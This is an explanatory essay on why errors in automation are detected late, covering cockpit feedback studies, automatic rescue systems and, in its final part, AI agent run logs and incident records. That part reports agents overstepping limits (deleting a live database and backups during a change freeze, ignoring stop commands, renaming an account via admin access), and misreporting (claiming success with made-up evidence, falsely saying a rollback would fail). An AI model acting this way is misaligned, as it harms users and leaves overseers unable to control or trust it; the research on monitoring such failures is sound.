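If crews correct errors late because the automation gives them too little feedback, better feedback could restore their chance to recover without making the automation do less. Norman argued this in 1989, disagreeing with the common complaint that aircraft and industrial plants had too much automation. He blamed machines of middling intelligence, which could take over a person's work in normal conditions but could not handle every abnormality or keep people informed as a colleague would.

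His clearest case is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot counteracted the pull to the right until it could correct no further, and the aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control. In another incident, an autopilot was compensating for a fuel leak by turning the control wheel to one side. All three crew members could have seen the wheel, but the pilots looked at it only after the flight engineer prompted a search by remarking that the fuel in one tank was falling unexpectedly, though he didn't know why.

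Norman also described an accident without automation. In 1979 the captain of a commuter aircraft became incapacitated, perhaps by a heart attack, while approaching Cape Cod. The first officer told him they were too low and got no answer, which was usual for this captain, and the aircraft crashed. In an earlier simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. These cases show that silence alone can delay detection of a problem. Automation still matters, because few captains ignore their colleagues, while most autopilots of the time gave no clear sign of how much correction they were applying.

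Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide the right feedback. A programmer could easily add a warning for a known fault, but not for an unforeseen one, and constant comments would irritate the crew. While writing the paper, he took part in an informal NASA simulator rerun of the fuel leak. The flight engineer again missed the turned wheel, even though he had read the incident report.

In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Mumaw (2024) makes a similar argument about modern cockpits. He wants the interface to show the automation's state and targets, its limits in reaching them, whether its data are valid, whether what it is doing is reasonable, and how to intervene. A warning about invalid data might have prevented the *Royal Majesty*'s grounding, and a reasonableness check might have flagged the Cali crew's turn towards a beacon 132 miles away.

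This explanation overlaps with Lützhöft and Dekker's, since they also wrote that more autonomous systems need to give more feedback. The two explanations differ on whether autonomy itself makes recovery harder. Researchers can test this by changing only the feedback and keeping the automation the same.

### Cues that pilots can feel

In *Good vibrations*, Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested whether 21 flight instructors in a flight simulator would notice when the automation changed mode without a command from them. A third of the instructors had only the usual visual display, a third wore a small vibrating device on the wrist, and a third had both. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), the group with only the display noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all.

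The vibration also sped up pilots' responses, from about five seconds to two in one case and by about a second for most other events. The 17% of changes that the display-only group missed matter more than these few seconds, because an error can go an hour without visible effect, and a pilot who misses a change may get no other clue until the aircraft does something odd.

Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, reports that touch cues helped most when the pilots were busiest, and did not make them worse at flying or at spotting other traffic. The cues could also carry a little information. Those on the inner and outer wrist signaled two kinds of mode change, and pilots confused them in only 7 of 168 cases, or about 4%.

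Cues at the edge of vision worked less well. *Peripheral visual feedback* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2001) compared the standard display with a more conspicuous version of the mode names and with a strip along the bottom of the monitors. Pilots detected more changes, and detected them faster, with either alternative, but they still missed a considerable number. A later experiment suggested that this was partly because such cues are harder to notice against a moving background of similar colours, which modern cockpit displays usually have.

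These experiments measured performance and changed only the feedback, so they are good evidence for Norman's view. But the pilots knew that detecting mode changes was part of their task. In the 747 experiment, airline pilots almost never called out a false mode, even when they had looked at it. Pilots can learn from a vibration that the mode has changed, but not that the new mode is wrong. If it accompanied every routine change for years, they might learn to ignore it, as many ships' officers ignore the alarms on their electronic charts. Ohio State University also noted that pilots sometimes missed the vibration when they were using that arm for something else.

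A cue for mode changes would have suited the problem on the *Royal Majesty*, whose receiver signalled its switch to dead reckoning with a chirp that nobody noticed. If the crew of Korean Air 007 left the autopilot in heading mode, the cue would not have helped them, because the mode never changed. It also would not have revealed the wrong pressure setting on the Airhub flight.

### Displays that show what will happen next

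Lützhöft and Dekker asked for displays that highlight changes, as the vibration does (event-based), help operators anticipate what the system will do (future-oriented), and let them spot something abnormal at a glance, without calculating (pattern-based). They also wanted automation to indicate how much difficulty it was having staying on target, which could have alerted the China Airlines crew to their failing engine.

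In *Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues tested a display of the aircraft's predicted path with ten airline crews in a NASA simulator. Existing displays show the planned route as a magenta line. The new display added a green line for the path the aircraft would follow over the next five minutes if nobody changed the settings, with circles marking where the automation would change mode.

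The two lines differ when, for example, a controller tells a descending crew to slow down early. The aircraft descends more gently while it slows, so it ends up above the planned path and seems certain to miss its next altitude restriction. But once it reaches the lower speed, it descends more steeply than planned and meets the restriction. Every pilot flying without the green line extended the speedbrakes to return to the planned path. The line let pilots see that this was unnecessary, and leaving the automation alone saved 500 pounds of fuel.

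Pilots can therefore misread automation that is working properly, and a prediction can correct them. Most of the other results were opinions. The pilots rated the system's acceptability at just over 6 out of 7, but the researchers did not plant errors for it to reveal, so we don't know whether it would help crews catch them. Many pilots forgot about the display and went back to using the speedbrakes when their workload rose. Etherington and colleagues thought training and daily use could solve this.

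The green line would show that an aircraft was about to fly level past the start of its descent, the error that most pilots left uncorrected in the 747 experiment. But it would show this only in the last five minutes, and it would not show a wrong waypoint two hours ahead. It also can't reveal errors in the data it uses. With the Airhub crew's altimeter setting, it would probably have predicted a perfect approach while the aircraft was 280 feet too low.

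There is better evidence that a display can help people recover when automation gives bad advice. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati with 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. A computer recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After a series of good recommendations, it gave one that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants had only the usual view from above, while the others also had a side view that showed altitudes.

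The first bad recommendation sharply reduced the share of conflicts that participants resolved, but much less so among those with the side view. They also did slightly better when the advice was good. Wickens called this possibility a "free lunch", meaning that the display limited the harm from a failure without reducing the benefits of automation. The side view showed the traffic itself, so participants could check the advice against it. A display that only explained the computer's reasoning might have helped less, because the computer had overlooked the other aircraft.

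Studies of displays that explain automation have had mixed results. Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies did not show that such displays improve performance on average, although other reviews have linked them to more accurate use of automation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that extra information improved performance only when a recommendation came with it. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (2024), Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues found that participants preferred information that helped them anticipate what would happen. But the added information did not consistently improve their awareness of the situation, and they tended to make decisions passively. People may therefore like an explanation without becoming better at catching the system's mistakes.

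Another experiment that Wickens describes suggests that feedback alone does not explain late recovery. Participants moved a simulated robot arm by hand without guidance, by hand along an orange guidance line, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After several hours of practice and six trials without faults, the seventh trial used wrong coordinates that sent the line into a table, and the proximity alarm also failed. Participants with the autopilot had done best while it worked, but they did worst on the seventh trial. Those who steered along the line themselves had also done better than those without it, and the wrong line reduced their performance only slightly.

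Both groups had the same misleading line, so the extra automation seems to have made recovery harder, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Norman later warned that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors become complacent. If he is right, better feedback has to regain their attention as well as inform them.

Little of this research has reached airline cockpits. Mumaw attributes this to economics in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*. Manufacturers want pilots to be able to move between models without qualifying again, and a new interface adds training costs and the risk of certification problems. He proposes a separate display that airlines could add to existing aircraft to show what the automation is doing and will do next.

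### Training for events that pilots do not expect

Airlines can change training faster than they can replace cockpits. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, the PARC/CAST report, recommended better training and procedures in the near term, and simpler modes with clearer feedback in the longer term.

The best-known test of whether such training carries over to real surprises is *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), by Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies in a Boeing 747 simulator, all of which the pilots had practised before: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure during take-off. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies came in the form used in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the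 same emergencies came unexpectedly.

Performance in this experiment suggests that some pilots had learned to complete the exercise better than to handle the emergency. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is a stall doesn't have to detect it or distinguish it from other problems, so the pilot mostly practises correcting it. For the *Manawanui*'s crew, detection and diagnosis were the hard part. However, Casner and colleagues compared familiar with unexpected events, not two training programmes, so their results don't measure how much a less predictable programme would help. Van Paassen (2024) argues that operators will continue to need simulator training with failures of both automation and equipment, even when AI supports the automation.

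Some airlines also teach pilots how to regain their composure after a shock. In *Recovery from startle and surprise*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 239 airline pilots who use one such technique, the "Reset Method", at work. The pilots felt that it reduced stress and made them better prepared mentally. The survey recorded only opinions, so it can't show whether they diagnosed problems faster or made fewer mistakes. Pilots who found the method useful may also have been more willing to reply.

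Some pilots did not use the method because they felt an urge to act quickly, and some because they found it hard to fit into the procedures for urgent situations such as an emergency landing. Vlaskamp and colleagues call this the "startle paradox", because the method is hardest to use when it would help most. Any such method also takes time, which adds to the correction time (C) unless it prevents a longer delay from a wrong diagnosis. Ten seconds spent calming down could have helped the Cali crew when they first became confused, but not after the terrain alarm sounded.

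### Automatic rescue from a crash

Feedback and training help only a person who can still respond. *Haptic Feedback for Flight Envelope Protection* (Van Baelen, 2020) describes control-stick vibrations that point towards a safer state, but the pilot must still act on them. A fighter pilot may lose consciousness in a hard turn and be unable to respond to any cue.

The US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began an escape manoeuvre at that moment, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the escape would only just clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up at about five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

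In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his aircraft went into a dive while his instructor radioed him to recover. The aircraft's automatic rescue system pulled it out of the dive, and he regained consciousness. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. An unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died without it, so such cases are strong evidence that the system saves lives. The evidence is weaker for pilots who were disoriented or distracted, because some might have noticed the ground in time.

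This is a counterexample to Lützhöft and Dekker's rule if it applies to all automation. The system monitors the whole flight without new instructions, and it adds a chance to recover after the pilot's own chance has gone. It has four features that the autopilot on Korean Air 007 lacked:

- **A narrow trigger.** It acts only when a crash is imminent. Its designers put avoiding harm and not hindering the pilot ahead of preventing collisions, so it waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up.
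- **An independent check.** It compares the aircraft's path with a map of the ground, so it doesn't depend on where the pilot believes the ground is.
- **A short action.** It controls the aircraft for seconds, which leaves little time for a hidden error to grow.
- **An easy handback.** It leaves the aircraft upright and climbing, and the pilot can override it.

The late trigger reduces false activations, which would be dangerous during low flying and might lead pilots to switch the system off. It also leaves little margin for error in the map or the aircraft's estimated position. The check works independently of the pilot but still relies on the navigation system. A system that acted on a false terrain warning, like those spoofing causes on airliners, would make the aircraft climb unnecessarily.

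Other automatic protections have acted when nothing was wrong. The deadliest example, MCAS, relied on a single sensor, but systems with several sensors can fail this way too. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight computers failed to filter out some of the spikes and twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced this to a flaw in how the computers handled spikes in a particular pattern. The crew kept control and landed safely, but no pilot could have acted in time to prevent the injuries from the first dive.

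### Emergency landing without a pilot

Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first approved in 2020, takes over a small aircraft when the pilot can't fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if it detects signs that the pilot is incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and terrain, announces the plan by radio, lands and stops on the runway. A pilot who recovers can disconnect it. Autoland needs far more autonomy than the F-16's system because it may have to fly for many minutes and make a series of decisions. That autonomy is easier to justify when nobody on board is able to fly the aircraft.

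It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system took over, broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. The operator later said both pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. They had left the system on because they faced cloud, ice and mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure.

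The landing shows that the system can work outside tests, but not that these pilots would have crashed without it. The system's announcement was also wrong, which could have misled controllers about who was able to fly the aircraft. It was still reasonable for the system to start automatically, because lack of oxygen can disable a crew before they realise anything is wrong, and a rescue that waited for proof could come too late.

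The operator said it also left the system on because the pilots could take back control only by giving up the automatic landing. Woods and Sarter had criticised airliner automation for forcing the same all-or-nothing choice. A system that let conscious pilots choose a different airport while it kept flying would be easier to direct, but designers would have to make sure that a confused pilot short of oxygen could not use the same controls to undo the rescue.

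## AI agents: run logs and incident records

An AI agent works in steps. At each step, a language model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reads the result before choosing the next. The software around the model usually saves each action and result in a log. A complete log contains every instruction the agent issued and every reply it received, unlike the record from Cali, where the pilots' entries were missing. Researchers can therefore find where an error entered and where it became visible, although they still have to judge which step was the mistake.

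### Early errors and late signs

For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues collected runs in which seven AI models attempted 89 tasks by typing commands to a computer. Of the 1,794 usable runs, 1,184 failed. In each failed run, annotators marked the error that led to the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. An AI model drafted these labels, and two people then reviewed each run and decided the final labels.

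| Moment in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Point of no return | About 12 |
| First visible sign | About 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

The agents often made the decisive error in the first quarter of the run, and often saw no sign of it until after recovery had become impossible. The error left no steps to recover in 39% of the failed runs and more than ten steps in 20%.

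One agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. It found out at step 23, when it tried to save the work and got an error saying there was no repository there.

The annotators marked step 6 as the point of no return, but the pages still existed at step 23, and copying them to the right folder would probably have been quick. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the label means they saw no later recovery, not that recovery was impossible. The medians therefore show when these agents stopped recovering, and a better agent might have recovered later. The gap of nine or ten steps between the error and the first sign of trouble is stronger evidence. It is a minimum for the detection time, because an agent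 can ignore that sign.

Successful and failed runs contained error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but the agents acted on at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. They recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, much as the *Manawanui*'s crew responded to a thruster failure that had not happened. In 26% of the failed runs, it claimed success with made-up evidence, which would further delay detection for anyone who read only the final report.

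Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second AI model could catch failures in progress by reading only the run so far. Its alarms were usually correct, but it caught at most 29% of the runs that had passed the point of no return, and its median warning came with no steps to spare. Giving the monitor the task's requirements, so that it could compare the agent's work with them, raised the share it caught from 3% to 22% among runs in which the agent had ignored a requirement.

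The models date from 2025, and the best combination of model and software completed only 45% of the tasks. Current agents are far more capable, so these failure rates are out of date, and the timing of the failures may be too.

The study also can't test Lützhöft and Dekker's rule directly, because every agent worked alone until the end. But agents would make such a test fairly easy. Researchers could plant the same error in many copies of one task and have a person check the work every five steps in some copies and every fifty in others. The log would show when the error was detected. Unlike with a ship, researchers could also measure when recovery became impossible, by attempting a correction from a saved copy of each step.

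### Evidence that no agent used

Wang, Wen and colleagues at Villanova University (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents working on research questions and programming tasks. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible symptom was 67% of the run. The 67% figure is less informative than it seems because the researchers defined the symptom as the wrong final answer or the end of the run, so any early error would have a long gap. Many of the runs were also short, and the median gap was only 5.5 steps.

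In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the symptom appeared. In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on it. Usually an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The *Royal Majesty*'s second officer likewise acknowledged his lookouts' reports without acting on them.

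The sample contains only failed runs, which limits what these percentages can show. If an agent had noticed the evidence and corrected the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been excluded, so the 88% does not estimate how often agents ignore contrary evidence. The same selection explains much of the finding that no agent's response fully removed an error. Zhao and colleagues' comparison with successful runs is better evidence that using the available signals affects whether a run succeeds.

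An AI model, Claude, did all the annotation, and the researchers did not measure its agreement with human annotators on the same questions. They did compare the step where Claude thought the error began with existing human labels for the decisive mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 runs. When they differed, Claude more often chose the earlier step, which is reasonable because it was looking for the origin of the error, while the human annotators had been looking for the step that decided the outcome.

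People can misread even a complete log. In 25 runs from one part of the larger collection, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The original labellers blamed one of the other agents in 21 of these runs.

Wang, Wen and colleagues also judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. They thought an independent reviewer that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, but they did not rerun any tasks to check.

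A run from a different collection, set in a simulated software company, illustrates how errors combine. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy the repository and start a server. It was logged in to the company's chat as an administrator, and it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not copied the repository and its account still had the wrong name.

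Like the crew of Korean Air 007, the agent had ample time to correct its mistake but never discovered it. The delay itself wasted time but did little other damage. The renamed account is a different kind of problem because other people use the system it belongs to, and restoring the agent's memory would not restore the account's old name.

### How autonomy changes the form of failure

None of the 95 Villanova runs changed a system shared with anyone else, so evidence about real harm has to come from incident reports. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026), analyses 695 incidents from two public databases. It classes 453 as low autonomy, meaning that a person took part in each contribution the system made. In the other 242, the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched.

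The team sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, and all 12 occurred at both levels. The table shows the four types that concern what happens after an error. One incident can count under several types.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Low-autonomy example | High-autonomy example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error before it has effects | 114 | 38 | A consultancy's report contained invented references | An access check that worked backwards went into more than 170 apps |
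| People see the failure but have no chance to stop it | 6 | 54 | A news alert announced a darts champion before the final | An agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds |
| An attempt to stop the system or take over fails | 25 | 17 | A chatbot continued sexual advances after users rejected them | An agent went on deleting emails despite repeated commands to stop |
| Nobody can repair the harm | 22 | 20 | False claims about a journalist returned after three days | An agent clearing one project's temporary files deleted a whole drive partition |

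Errors at low autonomy were usually in something the system had written, but at high autonomy they were more often actions the agent had taken. Undoing those actions depended on whether a backup or another means of recovery still existed.

The sharpest difference is in the second row, where 54 of the 60 cases were at high autonomy. But Wang, Zhu and colleagues warn that their counts describe publicised incidents, not how often each failure happens in use, and they draw no conclusions from differences in the size of the counts. The two groups also contain different products. Many low-autonomy cases involve chatbots, voice assistants or image generators, which could not have deleted a database. An error that nobody notices can't enter an incident database, so the first row must be an undercount at both levels.

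These incidents only partly fit Lützhöft and Dekker's rule. The backwards access check is a good example of a delayed error, since it passed unnoticed into many apps, one of which exposed 18,697 user records. The nine-second deletion is closer to the 737 MAX accidents, because the harm came almost at once and the agent had more authority than its user realised. An access key issued for managing web addresses could also delete the live database. Autonomy made it unlikely that anyone would be watching during those nine seconds, but a more limited key would have prevented the deletion whether or not anyone was watching.

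### The database that was not lost

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. In its messages, the agent called this a catastrophic failure and, as Fortune (2025) reported, told him that rolling the database back to an earlier state would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that the rollback had worked.

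Lemkin found out about the deletion while it could still be corrected. The agent's false statement about the rollback was dangerous because it could have made him give up. An aircraft's instruments can also mislead a crew about their options, but an agent can do so in fluent sentences, including a confession that makes the rest of the message more believable. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known what he has since learned.

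Replit's chief executive said the company had begun automatically separating test databases from live ones, was improving rollback, and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separating the databases limits the agent's authority, and better rollback gives people longer to recover.

Rollback makes it less dangerous to notice an error late, but some of the danger remains. According to Replit's *Data recovery* page, customers on its Core plan can restore a live database to any point in the last seven days. Someone who notices a deletion after an hour can easily undo it. If an agent instead corrupts a few prices and nobody notices until the eighth day, the last good copy is gone. Even on the sixth day, restoring the old database would also discard six days of genuine orders, unless someone could separate them from the damage.

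### People supervising agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the broadest picture of how people supervise agents, using data on the company's own products. Its coding agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but people who no longer approve each action can object only by interrupting, so their higher interruption rate doesn't show that they catch more errors or catch them sooner.

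*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, which covers 20,574 real sessions, describes developers constantly correcting agents by hand, even when they avoid major damage to their systems. It counts a failure only when the developer visibly objects, so, like the Dutch pilot survey, it cannot include errors that the person missed.

Experiments with known errors can include the errors that people don't notice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed.

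The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. People caught the fewest errors with a flowchart of its steps, and several accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. In the third study, people took about 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with this interface, compared with 271 using the ordinary log.

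Their accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new interface and 73% without it, a difference of two answers out of 48. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The study was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but it suggests that a clearer display can make people faster and more confident without making them much better at catching mistakes. This fits the mixed results for displays that explain automation.

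*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, work with silent defects, or visible failures. Here too, people who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

Better interfaces may also lead people to supervise more agents at once. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), participants with a new interface for running several coding agents finished more work and used about one more agent at a time. Their ratings of their own control did not change significantly. Whether an extra agent is worthwhile depends partly on how many errors the supervisor then misses.

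### Does supervising erode the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents ask for permission so often that people stop reading what they approve. People also lose practice at the work they delegate, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, and then can't judge it well. A new problem is that developers may train the next version of an agent on people's approvals. Careless approvals could then reward confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking, which would make the next round of supervision worse.

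The feedback loop is a reasonable prediction, but it has not yet been demonstrated. Its first two steps have some support from developers' own accounts and from research on people who rely on AI, though much of that research does not involve supervising agents. One cited study measured brain connectivity while people wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence about whether a programmer can still spot a bad command. A direct test would measure how well the same people catch agents' errors before and after months of supervising them.

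Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts and a person has to follow its actions as they happen. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting to agents is harder, and people may still manage it.

Their most useful proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's work and record whether the supervisor finds them. A company could use the results to decide when someone needs a break or retraining, and they would also show whether supervisors do get worse. They also suggest that people regularly do the task without AI, and write down their own view before they see the agent's.

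### What software can undo

An agent's mistakes can stay hidden much as mistakes on ships and aircraft do. The agent in the wrong folder, like the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot, kept working from a false position with no clear warning. Recovery is less similar. A person can usually pause an agent without making the situation worse, but an aircraft has to keep flying while its crew works out what is wrong. Software can also return to an earlier state, unlike a ship that has run aground.

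How much a rollback can repair depends on the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent believes from what it has changed in the world, and sorts the agent's actions into four groups. Some, such as reading a file, change nothing. Some, such as renaming an account, can be exactly reversed. Others can be offset but not erased, as when a refund makes up for a payment. The rest are irreversible or would take too much money or effort to put right.

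Messages and leaked data are the clearest irreversible cases. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that nobody can unsend an email. It adds that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordinating with the others. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) warns against treating a restored file as proof that a disclosure has been undone. If a company restores leaked customer records from a backup, anyone who copied them still has the copy.

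Engineers are building agents that can reverse more of what they do. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate agent to undo. But *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep running and retain memory over long periods, and found that only 27 included any way to roll back.

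Rollback can also cause a new error. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and then crashes, and its software restores it to a point before the payment. The agent has no memory of paying, so it pays again. Systems usually prevent this by giving each request a code so the bank can reject duplicates. But Wang, Wen and colleagues explain that an agent writes its request anew each time, so the second request may not match the first.

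Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its models were irreversible, and that a person was involved in some way in 73%. Claude made these classifications from limited context, and some of the actions may have been tests. A small share can also add up over a long task. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one:

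1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

In reality they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers, so most runs would contain none and a few would contain many.

Because irreversible actions are rare, an agent could ask for permission only before taking one. Its supervisor would then face about eight requests per thousand actions, few enough to read properly. But it is hard to know in advance which actions are irreversible. Deleting a database can be undone if a separate backup survives, but the agent that deleted one in nine seconds deleted the backups as well.
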